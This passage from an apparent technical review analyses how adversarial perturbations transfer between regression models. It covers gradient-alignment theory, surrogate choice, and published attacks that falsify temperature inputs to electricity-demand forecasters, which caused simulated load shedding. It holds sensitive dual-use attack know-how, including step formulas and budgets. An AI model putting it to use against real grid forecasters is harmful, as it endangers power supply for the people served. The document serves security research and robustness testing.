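The same remainder means that gradients at right angles don't rule out transfer. *TRS* (2021), which trains groups of image classifiers to have different weaknesses, proves lower and upper bounds on the probability that one attack fools two classifiers. Both bounds rise with gradient alignment, and they move closer together as the models become smoother. If the models are not smooth, their class boundaries can run close together and still be at right angles almost everywhere. The bounds apply only to classifiers because they concern changes of class, but the proofs start from the same expansion, so transfer without alignment is possible between regressors too. In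 the example with β = 4 and ε = 3, an attack made on a surrogate with zero alignment could still move the target's output by up to 18.

### Comparison with a random direction

A random direction has an average alignment of zero with the target's gradient, and its typical alignment (the root mean square) is 1/√d for d inputs. That is 0.58 for three inputs, 0.20 for 24 hourly temperatures and 0.036 for a digit image of 784 pixels. An alignment of 0.2 is more than five times the typical random value for the image, but about the same as that for the temperatures. The random-noise baseline matters most for regressors with few inputs, where even a useless surrogate can cause a sizeable shift. A surrogate with an alignment of 0.2 on the temperatures still has an advantage over random noise if its alignment is positive every day, because it always pushes the forecast the intended way, while noise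 pushes it the wrong way half the time.

Many perturbation directions can each be partly effective. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* that up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular perturbations (rounded down, or the input dimension d if that is smaller) can each achieve at least a fraction α of the largest first-order effect. The number is limited because the squared alignments of perpendicular directions with the gradient add up to at most 1. An attacker who accepts a fifth of the white-box effect can therefore choose from up to 25 such directions. The argument is purely geometric, so it holds for regressors too.

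Tramèr and colleagues measured only classifiers. On a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, they found an average of 44 perpendicular perturbations that changed the predicted class, and about 25 of these also fooled a deeper network. For two convolutional networks, the numbers were 15 and 2. They conclude that models are vulnerable to each other's attacks because the models share many harmful directions.

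Transfer also looks more complete on a classifier than it would on a regressor. Suppose an image is 1.64 from a linear classifier's boundary, and the attack follows the direction given by a surrogate with an alignment of 0.4. The image crosses the boundary after moving 1.64 / 0.4 = 4.1, so an attack with an L2 budget of 5 succeeds completely. A regressor has no boundary to cross, and the same surrogate would achieve 40% of the white-box shift. These distances are realistic. Tramèr and colleagues used a budget of 5 on digit images and reported a distance of 1.64 to the boundary in the attack direction, with the boundaries of two undefended networks 0.32 apart.

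### Equal predictions but different slopes

Suppose the target computes x₁ + x₂, the surrogate computes 3x₁ − x₂, and x₁ equals x₂ in every historical record. Both models return 2x₁ on every record, so testing on held-out records cannot distinguish them. To raise the surrogate's output under an L-infinity budget of ε, the attacker raises x₁ by ε and lowers x₂ by ε. The surrogate's output rises by 4ε, but the target's does not change because the two changes cancel. Under an L2 budget, the cosine between the two models' gradients is 0.45, so the attack has less than half the effect on the target that an attack using the target's own gradient would have.

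When inputs are correlated, even a surrogate that matches the target's predictions exactly on historical data does not guarantee that a perturbation will transfer at all, because the data contain no information about how the target responds when the inputs stop varying together. This is the extreme case of the earlier warning about held-out error.

The surrogate's odd weights could easily come from ordinary training. Gradient descent on these records always changes both weights by the same amount. If training starts from the weights (2, −2), it adds 1 to each and stops at (3, −1), so the difference between them stays at 4. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, would shrink that difference. Among all weights that fit the records, (1, 1) has the smallest sum of squares, so two models trained with slight weight decay would both end up close to it. Perturbations can therefore transfer well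 between two models partly because their training methods favor similar weights among the many that fit the records.

Real inputs are rarely identical, but nearly identical inputs cause almost the same problem. If x₁ and x₂ are temperatures at neighbouring weather stations that usually differ by 0.1°C, the two models' forecasts usually differ by 0.2 MW, which is too little to notice among forecast errors of 20 MW. An attack that moves each temperature by 1°C in opposite directions creates a difference of 2°C, 20 times the usual one.

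The attacker can avoid this by changing the inputs only in ways they have moved before. Raising both temperatures by ε moves both models by 2ε and is less likely to fail a data check. But this restriction can also weaken the attack. If the target is 3x₁ − x₂, a white-box attack can move it by 4ε, while the restricted attack moves it by only 2ε.

Tramèr and colleagues tested a perturbation of this kind on classifiers that distinguish the digits 3 and 7. They moved each image along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, without computing any model's gradient. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. Regression has no class averages, but an attacker could use each input's covariance with the outcome instead. Moving the inputs in proportion to these covariances raises the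 prediction of any linear regression fitted by least squares, unless all the covariances are zero. In the example with two equal inputs, this moves both by the same amount.

Tramèr and colleagues also give cases where transfer fails. In a thought experiment, two models use separate sets of inputs, so an attack on one leaves the other's inputs unchanged. For a regressor, this would happen if the target used data from one weather station and the attacker trained the surrogate on data from another. In an experiment with the same 3s and 7s, they added two pixels whose signs matched in every 7 and differed in every 3. The quadratic model learned to use this pattern, but the linear model couldn't represent it. Attacks had transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time on the original images. With the added pixels, they no longer transferred, although each model remained vulnerable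 to attacks made directly on it.

*Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) includes a theorem on when matching predictions imply matching gradients. The theorem covers models whose outputs are lists of numbers, so it applies to regressors. Both models' slopes must change gradually, and their predictions must match on a shifted version of the data, whose points lie at most τ from the originals on average. The bound on the gradient gap divides the squared prediction gap by τ², because predictions at very close points give little information about slopes. The bound also grows with the number of inputs. The theorem gives no guarantee in the example with equal inputs, because the models match on the records but not on data shifted so that x₁ and x₂ differ.

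### When the shift reduces the error

A directional attack needs only a shift in the right direction. An error-maximising attack also depends on where the target's prediction starts. Let r be the target's residual, which is its prediction minus the true outcome, and let D be the shift. The squared error changes by

```
(r + D)² − r²  =  2rD + D²
```

With r = 2 and D = −3, the squared error changes by −12 + 9 = −3, falling from 4 to 1. The attack has moved the prediction a long way but made it more accurate. A shift improves accuracy whenever it is towards the true outcome and less than twice the size of the residual.

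An attack can reduce the target's error even if the attacker knows the true outcome and the surrogate's slopes match the target's exactly. Suppose the outcome is 100, the target predicts 102 and the surrogate predicts 99. Because the surrogate's prediction is too low, the attacker perturbs the input to lower it further. The same perturbation lowers the target's prediction from 102 to 99, which reduces its error from 2 to 1. The gradient of the squared error contains the residual as a factor, so when the two models' residuals have opposite signs, their loss gradients point in opposite directions even if their input gradients align perfectly.

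This problem doesn't arise for binary classifiers in the loss used by Demontis and colleagues, because the label fixes the direction in which to push the score and is the same for both models. Their measure of alignment compares loss gradients, so for an error-maximising attack on a regressor it equals the alignment of the input gradients when the two models' residuals share a sign, and the negative of that alignment when they don't.

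The residuals of two accurate models usually have the same sign, because both include the part of the outcome that no input explains. If the residuals follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero, their signs differ 14% of the time at a correlation of 0.9 and a third of the time at 0.5. The signs are most likely to differ when the residuals are small, and shifting a prediction by more than twice its residual increases the error whichever way it moves. Opposite signs therefore weaken small attacks more than large ones.

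As calculated earlier, shifting predictions up or down at random doesn't change the MAE on average if the shift D is smaller than the residual r. It still raises the RMSE, because the 2rD terms cancel on average and the mean squared error rises by D². For example, if r = 2 and D = 1, the squared errors are 9 and 1, which average 5 instead of the original 4.

### Target sensitivity and surrogate complexity

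Demontis and colleagues identify three influences on transfer: the size of the target's gradient, how closely the surrogate's gradient aligns with it, and how much the surrogate's loss varies when the attacker trains it on a different sample of data. This variation matters because an attack found on an unstable surrogate may exploit a feature that exists only in that one training run.

They tested these ideas on digit images and Android malware, training a high-complexity and a low-complexity version of each type of classifier. For neural networks, the high-complexity version had no weight decay. The low-complexity targets had smaller gradients and resisted white-box attacks better. As surrogates, the low-complexity versions produced attacks that transferred better on average. On the digits, surrogates trained on a fifth of the data did about as well as those trained on all of it. Alignment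 also correlated with the ratio of the target's error rates under surrogate and white-box attacks, as the derivation predicts.

The target's sensitivity also matters for regressors, where it is easier to interpret. Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing gradient sizes across different types of classifier, but a tester can compare two demand forecasters directly because both have slopes in megawatts per degree. A low slope is not always desirable, since a forecaster that ignored temperature would be immune to false temperatures but would also miss the extra demand on hot days.

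The advice to use a simple surrogate needs more caution. Its rationale, that simpler models have more stable slopes, applies equally to regression, but a surrogate can be too simple to have the right slopes. In the toy region, demand rises with temperature in summer and falls in winter. A linear surrogate fitted to the whole year has the same temperature slope in both seasons, so its perturbations push the forecast the wrong way in at least one. A network with weight decay can represent both seasons and still be fairly smooth.

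Attackers can't check the alignment because they would need the target's gradient. Consistent with this, *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) summarises a result by Katzir and Elovici on image classifiers, that it is almost impossible to predict reliably whether a particular misleading image will fool an unseen model. Average alignment may indicate how well an attack will do over a year of forecasts, but the alignment on any single day could be quite different from that average.

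### Smoother and undertrained surrogates

Small ripples in a surrogate barely affect its predictions but can greatly change its slope. For example, if the target is 10x, with a single input x, and the surrogate is 10x + 0.5 · sin(40x), their predictions never differ by more than 0.5. But the surrogate's slope is 10 + 20 · cos(40x), which swings between −10 and 30 and is negative for a third of all inputs. At those inputs, an FGSM attack meant to raise the target's prediction lowers it instead. BIM with very small steps stops at the top of the ripple where it starts, at most 0.105 away. With a budget of 0.5, a white-box attack would raise the target's prediction by 5, while BIM on the surrogate raises it by at most 1.05.

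In *LRS*, Wu, Luo and Wunsch (2023) removed such ripples from surrogate image classifiers by retraining them for ten passes through the data with penalties on the size of their gradients and on their curvature. On small colour images, with perturbations of at most 4/255 per pixel, the attack's average success rate against five other networks rose from 38.8% to 68.9%. The rate was 58.9% with the gradient penalty alone and 64.2% with the curvature penalty alone. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out of the first-order formula, so the gradient penalty must have helped by changing the gradient's direction or making it steadier.

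Stopping the training early can have a similar effect. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) saved a copy of each surrogate after every pass through the data and used each copy to attack other image classifiers. For one pair of separately trained networks of the same design, attacks made on copies from passes 20 to 40 transferred best, although the fully trained networks came from passes 80 to 89. A momentum attack cut the target's accuracy to 2.2% when made on the best early copy, compared with 15.6% when made on the fully trained copy. Miller and Vosoughi attribute this to lower curvature and fewer local peaks in the loss. On a larger image collection, however, attacks made on one of the five surrogate designs worked slightly better against three of five targets when the surrogate was fully trained.

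These experiments all concern image classifiers, but the ripple example shows that the mechanism also applies to regressors. Weight decay and early stopping are not interchangeable, because in the example with two equal inputs, weight decay reduces the initial difference between the weights, while early stopping leaves it unchanged.

Smoothness also can't make up for learning the wrong function. The surrogate 3x₁ − x₂ is linear, so it has no curvature, yet its L-infinity attack has no effect on the target. Recent theory for classifiers accounts for both factors. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) bounds how much effect an attack loses in transfer, based on how flat the surrogate's loss is around the perturbed input and how much the surrogate and target differ. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) likewise combines a flatness term with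 the largest gap between the two models' losses near that input. A flatter surrogate doesn't by itself reduce that gap. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) analyses attacks computed on several surrogates and finds a trade-off between how strongly the attack affects the surrogates and how diverse they are.

*Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy* (Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto, 2022) shows how far the gradients of separately trained image classifiers agree. The method steps along a surrogate's gradient and queries the target to check that each step helps. With one surrogate and no other source of directions, it succeeded on 76%, 59% or 38% of images, depending on the target network. With four surrogates of different designs, it succeeded on between 80% and 99%. Most of these networks therefore share useful gradient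 directions, but a single surrogate often lacks one that works. An attacker who cannot query the target should expect lower success rates, because the queries filtered out harmful steps.

### Theory and evidence from regression

A search found no theories of transfer from 2025 or 2026 written specifically for regressors. The closest work is by Liang and colleagues, who measure an attack by how far it moves the output. Their first measure is the transfer ratio, calculated from this movement instead of from the extra error. For a single output and a small L2 budget, it equals the absolute value of the gradient alignment. A surrogate whose slopes were all the reverse of the target's would therefore score a perfect 1, although its attacks would push every forecast the wrong way. Their second measure, which is based on the direction of the movement, would also be 1 if the direction were always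 reversed. Liang and colleagues study whether one model can be adapted to another's task, where a reversed output is easy to correct, but a tester of directional attacks should keep the sign.

An experiment tested the measures on an artificial regression task with 50 inputs and 10 outputs, using networks with one hidden layer. As theory predicts, the gap between the two models' gradients was larger when one model could not be adapted as well to match the other. The surrogates were copies of a trained network with random numbers added to the weights, so the experiment doesn't show how well two independently trained regressors align.

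*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to solve linear regression problems from examples supplied in the input. The attacks altered features in that input to push the prediction towards a chosen value. They transferred well between transformers with three or six layers, but transfer became steadily worse as the models grew, even when surrogate and target had the same architecture and differed only in the random weights from which training began. An attacker who knows a target's exact architecture may therefore still train a surrogate whose attacks don't transfer.

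## The load-forecasting experiment with historical data and with queries

The theory explains when a perturbation should transfer between regressors, but it doesn't predict how much of its effect will carry over. Chen and colleagues measured this on electricity-demand forecasters by attacking the same three networks in two ways, once with a surrogate trained on historical data and once with slopes estimated from queries. Comparing the results shows how much less effective an attack is when the attacker never queries the target.

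### The forecasters and the two attacks

The networks forecast Switzerland's hourly electricity demand, which is normally between 6,500 and 9,500 MW. Their inputs are past demand, day-ahead weather forecasts for Zurich, Basel, Lucerne and other cities, and indicators for the hour, day of the week and season. The data run from January 2015 to May 2017, and the demand figures come from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Chen and colleagues trained on 80% of the data and used the remaining 20% for both validation and testing.

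One network is feed-forward, with four layers, and takes in all the past hours at once. The other two, a simple recurrent network and an LSTM, have three layers each and read the hours in order, carrying information from each hour to the next. The LSTM can retain information for longer.

The attacker may change only the temperatures, each by at most 4°F (2.2°C), which is an L-infinity budget. Both attacks repeatedly step according to the signs of the slopes, and they differ mainly in how they get the slopes. The surrogate attacker calculates them on the surrogate. The query attacker queries the target with a temperature slightly raised and then slightly lowered, and divides the difference between the forecasts by the difference between the temperatures. On the toy forecaster's hot day, afternoon temperatures of 28.1 and 27.9°C would give forecasts of 1,047.2 and 1,044.8 MW, which yields the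 correct slope of 12 MW per degree.

### Forecast errors

The table gives each network's MAPE. The last column is the increase in error from the surrogate attack divided by the increase from the query attack. For the LSTM, these increases are 7.53 and 10.36 percentage points, a ratio of about 0.73.

| Network | No attack | Surrogate attack | Query attack | Surrogate's share of the extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
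| Feed-forward | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% | 97% |
| Recurrent | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% | 82% |
| LSTM | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% | 73% |

At a demand of 8,000 MW, these percentages equal an average error for the recurrent network of 126 MW without an attack, 786 MW under the surrogate attack, and 934 MW under the query attack.

The query attack does similar damage to all three networks, adding between 10.1 and 11.4 points. The surrogate attack adds 11.0 points on the feed-forward network but only 7.5 on the LSTM. An attacker who can query the LSTM can therefore mislead it about as easily as the others, but a surrogate approximates its slopes less accurately. Chen and colleagues give a similar explanation for the general advantage of queries, that slopes measured on the target are more accurate than slopes taken from another model. They don't discuss why the gap is widest for the LSTM. The table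 has one figure per case and no measure of spread, so the gap of 0.37 points on the feed-forward network could be due to chance.

A transfer ratio compares the surrogate attack with a white-box one, so the shares in the last column are not quite transfer ratios. But Chen and colleagues also ran white-box attacks on the recurrent network and found that the query attack caused a similar MAPE, so the transfer ratio for that network should be around 0.8.

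Extra error also slightly understates how far the attacks moved the forecasts. If every forecast moved by more than its original error, and the original forecasts were too high as often as too low, the MAPE under attack equals the average shift. Under those assumptions, the surrogate attack moved the forecasts 97%, 84% and 76% as far as the query attack did.

The surrogate attack also controlled the direction of the forecast error. In a 300-hour test on the recurrent network, it raised the forecasts for the first 150 hours and lowered them for the rest, as intended. A perturbation of 1°F moved the forecast by more than 500 MW in some hours, while 5°F produced errors above 1,200 MW. The effect seems to have grown much more slowly than the perturbation, so scaling up the damage from a small perturbation would probably overestimate the damage from a large one.

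### Simulated effects on a power system

Chen and colleagues then used the false forecasts to run a simulated power system with seven generators, 11,900 MW of capacity and no limits on transmission lines. Each day, the simulated operator uses the forecast to decide which generators to run the next day, with a reserve of 3%. Only those generators are available to meet the next day's actual demand. If they fall short, the operator has to cut off some customers, which is called load shedding.

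When the attacker lowered the forecasts using temperature changes of up to 4°F, the surrogate attack caused load shedding on 19 of 70 days and the query attack on 22. The forecasts sometimes fell by more than 1,000 MW, while a 3% reserve on 8,000 MW is 240 MW. Raising the forecasts made the operator start unneeded generators. On some days this cost as much as four or five hours of normal operation, at about $72,000 an hour.

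The schedules also broke limits on how quickly generators can change their output, on 63 days under the surrogate attack and 60 under the query attack. Chen and colleagues give no such count for unattacked forecasts, so it isn't clear how many of these violations the attacks caused. The surrogate attack caused smaller forecast errors but violations on slightly more days. This is possible because the limits depend on how the forecast changes from hour to hour as well as on its size.

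Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, also found that large forecast errors did not always cause large losses. They simulated factories that schedule production around forecast electricity prices, and gave the attacker white-box access to the price forecaster. An attack that pushed the forecast towards an upside-down version of the day's prices cost the factories more than one that maximised the error. Even so, the factories kept more than 90% of their savings from flexible production when the perturbations were small enough to be hard to notice.

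In a follow-up paper, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019) extended the demand attack to two standard test grids, which have 14 and 118 connection points and include limits on power lines. The attacker queries a recurrent network and falsifies the demand forecasts for selected points. Both grids have more than 1.5 times the capacity needed for the yearly peak, and neither sheds load when the forecasts are not attacked.

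On the smaller grid, an attacker who knew its layout and could change temperatures by 5°F caused load shedding on more than 100 of 122 test days. Falsifying the forecast for a single point was enough on more than 40 days. An attacker who didn't know the layout chose points at random and needed to falsify more of them for the same effect. For the larger grid, the paper shows only one example day. The surrogate results in an appendix repeat the earlier figures, so they are not a second measurement.

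These simulations show what false forecasts could do if operators acted on them without correction. Chen and colleagues expect a model with more constraints on generation to show worse effects. But the simulated operator can't start another generator once demand exceeds the forecast, which makes the damage look larger.

### How much the surrogate attacker already had

Chen and colleagues call the surrogate attack black-box, although the attacker knows the target's network type and trains the surrogate on the target's own records. They did not test how much weaker the attack would be if the attacker had fewer records or different ones.

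The surrogates may have resembled the targets even more closely. The appendix lists one set of sizes and training lengths for each type of network and no separate settings for the surrogates. If the surrogates used the same settings, they would have differed from the targets in little more than the random numbers used in training. The shares of 73% to 97% therefore come from a case that favours the attacker.

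An outsider could realistically have part of this advantage for national demand, because the demand records are public, but would still have to guess which cities, weather provider and years the operator used. A fifth of the data was enough for Demontis and colleagues' surrogates on digit classifiers, but this may not hold for demand forecasters.

The size of the response suggests that the shared records mattered. If real demand changed by 500 MW for every 1°F, a change of 6°F would move it across its whole normal range of 3,000 MW, yet Swiss temperatures vary by far more than that over a year. At those hours, the network must have reacted much more strongly to the false temperatures than demand reacts to real ones. The attack likely exploited slopes that the records barely constrain, for example by warming one city and cooling its neighbour. The earlier example of two nearly identical inputs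 shows how a network can learn such slopes without losing accuracy. Errors could also have built up over time, because the model can use its own forecasts as inputs for later hours.

If the first explanation is right, the perturbations transferred because the surrogate had learned nearly the same unconstrained slopes as the target. Two networks are more likely to learn similar slopes when they share training records, network type and training method. A surrogate trained on other cities or years might forecast demand equally well yet produce perturbations that transfer much worse.

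The experiment also lacks a random-noise baseline. Shifting every temperature by the same amount would be another useful test, because it would show how much damage an attacker could do without a model, knowing only that cold weather raises demand. Without these comparisons, readers can't tell from the table how much the surrogate contributed.

The query attack is closer to a true black-box attack because the attacker doesn't need the training records or have to know the type of network. Chen and colleagues say that the attacker can make only a limited number of queries, but they don't say how many. Their method needs two queries for every temperature value at every step, and they don't report how many temperature values or steps they used. They introduce queries for an attacker who can't get historical demand records, yet past demand is one of the model's inputs. The attacker would have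 to get the recent values some other way, or use a forecasting service that fills them in.

Neither attack needs much computing power. On an ordinary laptop, training took 13 seconds for the feed-forward network, 48 for the recurrent one and 144 for the LSTM. Computing a perturbation took 0.13 to 0.58 seconds with a surrogate and 0.08 to 0.25 seconds with queries. The query times are for a target on the same laptop, and a remote service would answer more slowly.

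### Later studies of demand, wind and solar forecasts

A non-exhaustive search found no independent replication of the surrogate results. It also found no demand, wind or solar study from 2025 or 2026 that trained a surrogate on fewer records than the target, or on different ones. The closest match is *Assessment of Spatiotemporally Coordinated Cyberattacks*, which covers renewable-energy forecasts. In its black-box scenario, the attacker trains surrogates of the operator's models and uses them to choose false weather data.

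Much of the other work is white-box. *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023), for example, finds the best possible attack on a demand forecaster by solving an exact optimisation problem, which requires the network's parameters. Kortmann and Cramer also used white-box attacks in their price study and describe black-box attacks as generally less potent. In the Swiss results, surrogate attacks were less potent than white-box attacks, but query attacks did about as much damage to the recurrent network as white-box attacks did.

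Wind forecasting models may respond to attacks differently from demand forecasting models. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) found that an LSTM for individual wind farms was fairly robust to every attack they tried. Kortmann and Cramer report that Yang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial false data injection attacks on deep learning-based short-term wind speed forecasting*, found the models especially vulnerable when winds were strong. A test on calm days could therefore miss much of the risk.

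Researchers also disagree about which data an attacker could plausibly change. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) criticises earlier attacks on renewable-energy forecasts for assuming that the attacker has direct access to the forecasting system's outputs or to past generation data. The attacker in this paper instead corrupts the observations that go into a weather model.

*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) uses queries to avoid the assumptions about training records and network type. The two target models, an LSTM and an LSTM combined with a convolutional network, forecast the demand of US buildings from the previous 72 hours of data. The attacker estimates the slopes as in the Swiss study, but at each step changes only the weather values with the steepest slopes.

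With ten values changed per step, this attack increased the mean squared error 2.4 times as much as PGD on the LSTM and 3.4 times as much on the combined network. This gap would be surprising if PGD could change every weather value. PGD probably had fewer kinds of weather data to work with, since in a later test it changes 72 values, the equivalent of one per hour. Chao and colleagues don't report separate errors for query-estimated and white-box slopes, so their results don't show how much weaker the attack is when it relies on queries.

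They then simulated restoring power after a blackout. In one section of the test grid, false values for four weather inputs were enough to make the restoration plan fail and leave 81% of demand unserved. In the run they describe in detail, the attacked forecast for this section was 2,822 kW, only 0.8% below the actual demand of 2,844 kW. The unattacked Swiss forecasters had average errors of about twice that, so a plan with so little spare capacity could easily fail without an attacker.

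*Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also assumes an attacker who can query a demand forecaster but can't see its parameters or its clean training data, though this attacker falsifies electricity readings instead of temperatures. The targets are large pretrained models, some built on language models, which can forecast a region's demand after seeing few or no examples from it. Obtaining the region's historical data therefore no longer gives an attacker the target's training set. Attacks built on a surrogate trained on that data would have to transfer to a model that learned mostly from other data, which the Swiss experiment did not test.

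## Experiments on transfer between different regression models

The attacker in the Swiss experiment knew the target's network type and trained a surrogate of the same type. Several studies have instead computed a perturbation on one type of regressor and applied it to another, which is closer to the situation of an attacker who has to guess the target's type. In most of them, the surrogate and target still learn from the same records, so the results show how much a wrong guess about the model weakens the attack, but not how much poorer data would weaken it.

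### Convolutional and recurrent networks

Mode and Hoque trained three networks on each of two data sets. One was a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters along the series. The other two were recurrent networks, an LSTM and a GRU, which is similar to the LSTM but has fewer internal parts. The first data set contains nearly four years of electricity readings from a single household. The networks forecast the household's active power from 14 hours of data, including voltage and current. The second contains five years of Google share prices and trading volumes, and the networks forecast the next day's opening price from 60 days of data.

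The attack budget allowed each normalised input to change by up to 0.2, which is a fifth of its range if the data were scaled from 0 to 1. BIM took 200 steps of 0.001, just enough to reach this limit. The table gives the percentage increase in the target's RMSE, first for a perturbation computed on the surrogate and then for one computed on the target. Both increases are relative to the same unattacked error, so dividing the first by the second gives the transfer ratio.

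| Surrogate → target | Household: surrogate attack | Household: white-box | Ratio | Shares: surrogate attack | Shares: white-box | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN → LSTM | 18.7% | 22.9% | 82% | 24.1% | 27.2% | 89% |
| CNN → GRU | 18.1% | 21.7% | 83% | 23.4% | 28.9% | 81% |
| LSTM → CNN | 16.9% | 25.9% | 65% | 18.6% | 35.2% | 53% |
| LSTM → GRU | 11.2% | 21.7% | 52% | 16.4% | 28.9% | 57% |
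| GRU → CNN | 16.5% | 25.9% | 64% | 19.7% | 35.2% | 56% |
| GRU → LSTM | 11.7% | 22.9% | 51% | 16.3% | 27.2% | 60% |

The CNN was the best surrogate on both data sets. Attacks made with it did more damage to the GRU than attacks made with the LSTM, and more damage to the LSTM than attacks made with the GRU, although the GRU and LSTM are more closely related to each other than to the CNN. An attacker who chose a recurrent surrogate because the target was recurrent would therefore have chosen the worse one. Mode and Hoque do not test the cause of this pattern, and they give one figure per surrogate-target pair with no measure of spread.

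With FGSM, some transferred perturbations raised a model's error more than white-box ones did. On the share prices, the CNN's perturbation raised the LSTM's RMSE by 16.9%, while the LSTM's own raised it by 12.9%, a ratio of 131%. This was probably because one full-sized step along the LSTM's own gradient overshot. BIM raised the white-box increase to 27.2% and lowered the ratio to 89%. A tester who reports only FGSM ratios could therefore mistake a weak white-box attack for strong transfer.

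The same pattern appears in a second study, on aircraft engines. Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*, attacked networks that estimate how many operating cycles remain before an engine fails. The data come from a NASA simulation with 21 sensors per engine, 14 of which give varying readings. The attack budget was 0.3 on normalised readings. In the table below, the white-box RMSE is calculated from the percentage increases that Mode and Hoque report, and the ratio compares the increases over the unattacked RMSE.

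| Surrogate → target | Unattacked RMSE | Surrogate attack (BIM) | White-box (BIM) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN → LSTM | 5.8 | 28.5 | 32.1 | 86% |
| CNN → GRU | 5.8 | 24.1 | 31.5 | 71% |
| LSTM → CNN | 7.9 | 31.1 | 39.1 | 74% |
| LSTM → GRU | 5.8 | 18.7 | 31.5 | 50% |
| GRU → CNN | 7.9 | 30.5 | 39.1 | 72% |
| GRU → LSTM | 5.8 | 19.5 | 32.1 | 52% |

The two recurrent networks, the LSTM and GRU, were again poor surrogates for each other. The CNN transferred well even though it has a different design and reads 100 cycles of data instead of 80.

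Overestimating an engine's remaining life by 20 or 30 cycles can delay maintenance until the engine fails, and underestimating it by that much takes a sound engine out of service. In one white-box example, BIM cut the CNN's estimate for an engine from 132 to 78 cycles.

Neither study compares the transferred perturbations with random noise of the same size. This omission matters especially for the engines, because Mode and Hoque mention that in their earlier work a very small amount of random sensor noise badly disturbed such estimates. Theory suggests that noise explains only a little of the transfer. The network has 1,120 inputs (14 sensors over 80 cycles), and if all had slopes of similar size, noise with random signs would typically produce about 3% of the white-box shift. But noise could produce much more if the network relies mostly on a few recent readings.

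### A neural network and a linear model

A surrogate can also be a different kind of model from its target. Meng and colleagues transferred perturbations between a network with two hidden layers and ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The models estimated people's reaction times from 64 channels of EEG. For each of 17 people, the researchers trained both models on a random 90% of that person's trials, so an attacker would have needed recordings of the person under attack.

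The attacks aimed to raise the output by 0.2. Perturbations made on the network raised the ridge regression's output by less than the network's, but Meng and colleagues still describe the change as dramatic. They found much the same when they made perturbations on the ridge regression and applied them to the network. They show these results only as a graph, without an exact transfer ratio.

The white-box results show why transfer differs between the two directions. CW-R, the attack with the smallest perturbations, needed an average L2 change of 3.7 on the network and 6.8 on the ridge regression. A perturbation just large enough for the network is therefore usually too small to move the ridge regression's output by the full 0.2, however well the slopes align. If the output rose in proportion to the perturbation, a change of 3.7 would raise it by about 0.11 at best. A perturbation made for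 the ridge regression is nearly twice as large as the network requires, so it could reach the attack's threshold on the network even with an alignment not much above a half.

Attacks that stop once the surrogate's prediction has shifted by a fixed amount thus favour surrogates whose predictions are harder to shift than the target's. To compare surrogates fairly, a tester should give them all the same budget.

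### One change per reading

Su and colleagues measured transfer under a constraint: each past reading is used in many forecasts, and the attacker must give it the same false value in all of them. This greatly weakens the attack.

Suppose a reading is an input to three forecasts, and raising it by one unit changes their losses by +5, −2 and −1. If the attacker could change the reading separately for each forecast, they would raise it for the first and lower it for the other two, increasing the total loss by 5 + 2 + 1 = 8. If all three forecasts share the same value, the attacker does best by raising it, which increases the total loss by 5 − 2 − 1 = 2.

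In slightly simplified notation, their method of combining the gradients is:

```
g(t) = Σ ∂L_i / ∂v(t)        over all windows i that contain reading t
m(t) ← μ · m(t) + g(t) / ‖g(t)‖₁
p(t) ← clip( p(t) + α · |v(t)| · sign(m(t)) )
```

A window is the block of readings behind one forecast. L_i is the loss of forecast i, v(t) the reading at time t, p(t) its perturbation and m(t) the running total from the momentum rule. The clip keeps p(t) within a fraction ε of the reading's size. In the example, g is 2, so the attacker raises the reading. (Su and colleagues print v(t) in the last line where the formula above has |v(t)|. With a negative reading, their version would step the wrong way.)

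At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of every window once and sums the entries that belong to the same timestamp. This takes about as much computation as PGD. A simpler version handles one timestamp at a time and needs a gradient for each of the 96 readings in a window.

The resulting perturbation is consistent, but an attacker could compute it in this form only for a finished record. Each reading is the last entry in one window and the first entry in another, which covers 96 readings and is followed by 96 outcomes. The sum for a reading therefore includes outcomes from up to 191 steps later, or almost eight days in hourly data. An attacker falsifying readings as they arrive would have to predict these outcomes.

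To compare their method with FGSM and other attacks, Su and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each window and picked one at random for each reading. In the example, this lowers the reading two times out of three and reduces the total loss by 0.67 on average, which helps the forecaster. Part of the advantage they report therefore comes from adapting the older attacks poorly. In a white-box test, their own method did nearly as well with one step as with ten or more, which suggests that most of its strength comes from adding up the gradients.

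### Transfer among current forecasters

This study uses four different types of model. FreTS applies fully connected layers to the frequencies in a series, SegRNN is a recurrent network that processes a series in segments, TimesNet is convolutional and iTransformer is a transformer. Each takes 96 steps as input and forecasts the next 96. All four were trained on the same 70% of each data set, and the attacker could change every reading by up to 10% of its value.

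The table shows how much the accumulated attack raised the mean squared error on ETTh1, a data set of measurements from electricity transformers. The diagonal entries are white-box results.

| Surrogate | FreTS attacked | SegRNN attacked | TimesNet attacked | iTransformer attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreTS | 10.5% (white-box) | 9.2% | 5.6% | 9.9% |
| SegRNN | 8.7% | 10.6% (white-box) | 7.5% | 10.6% |
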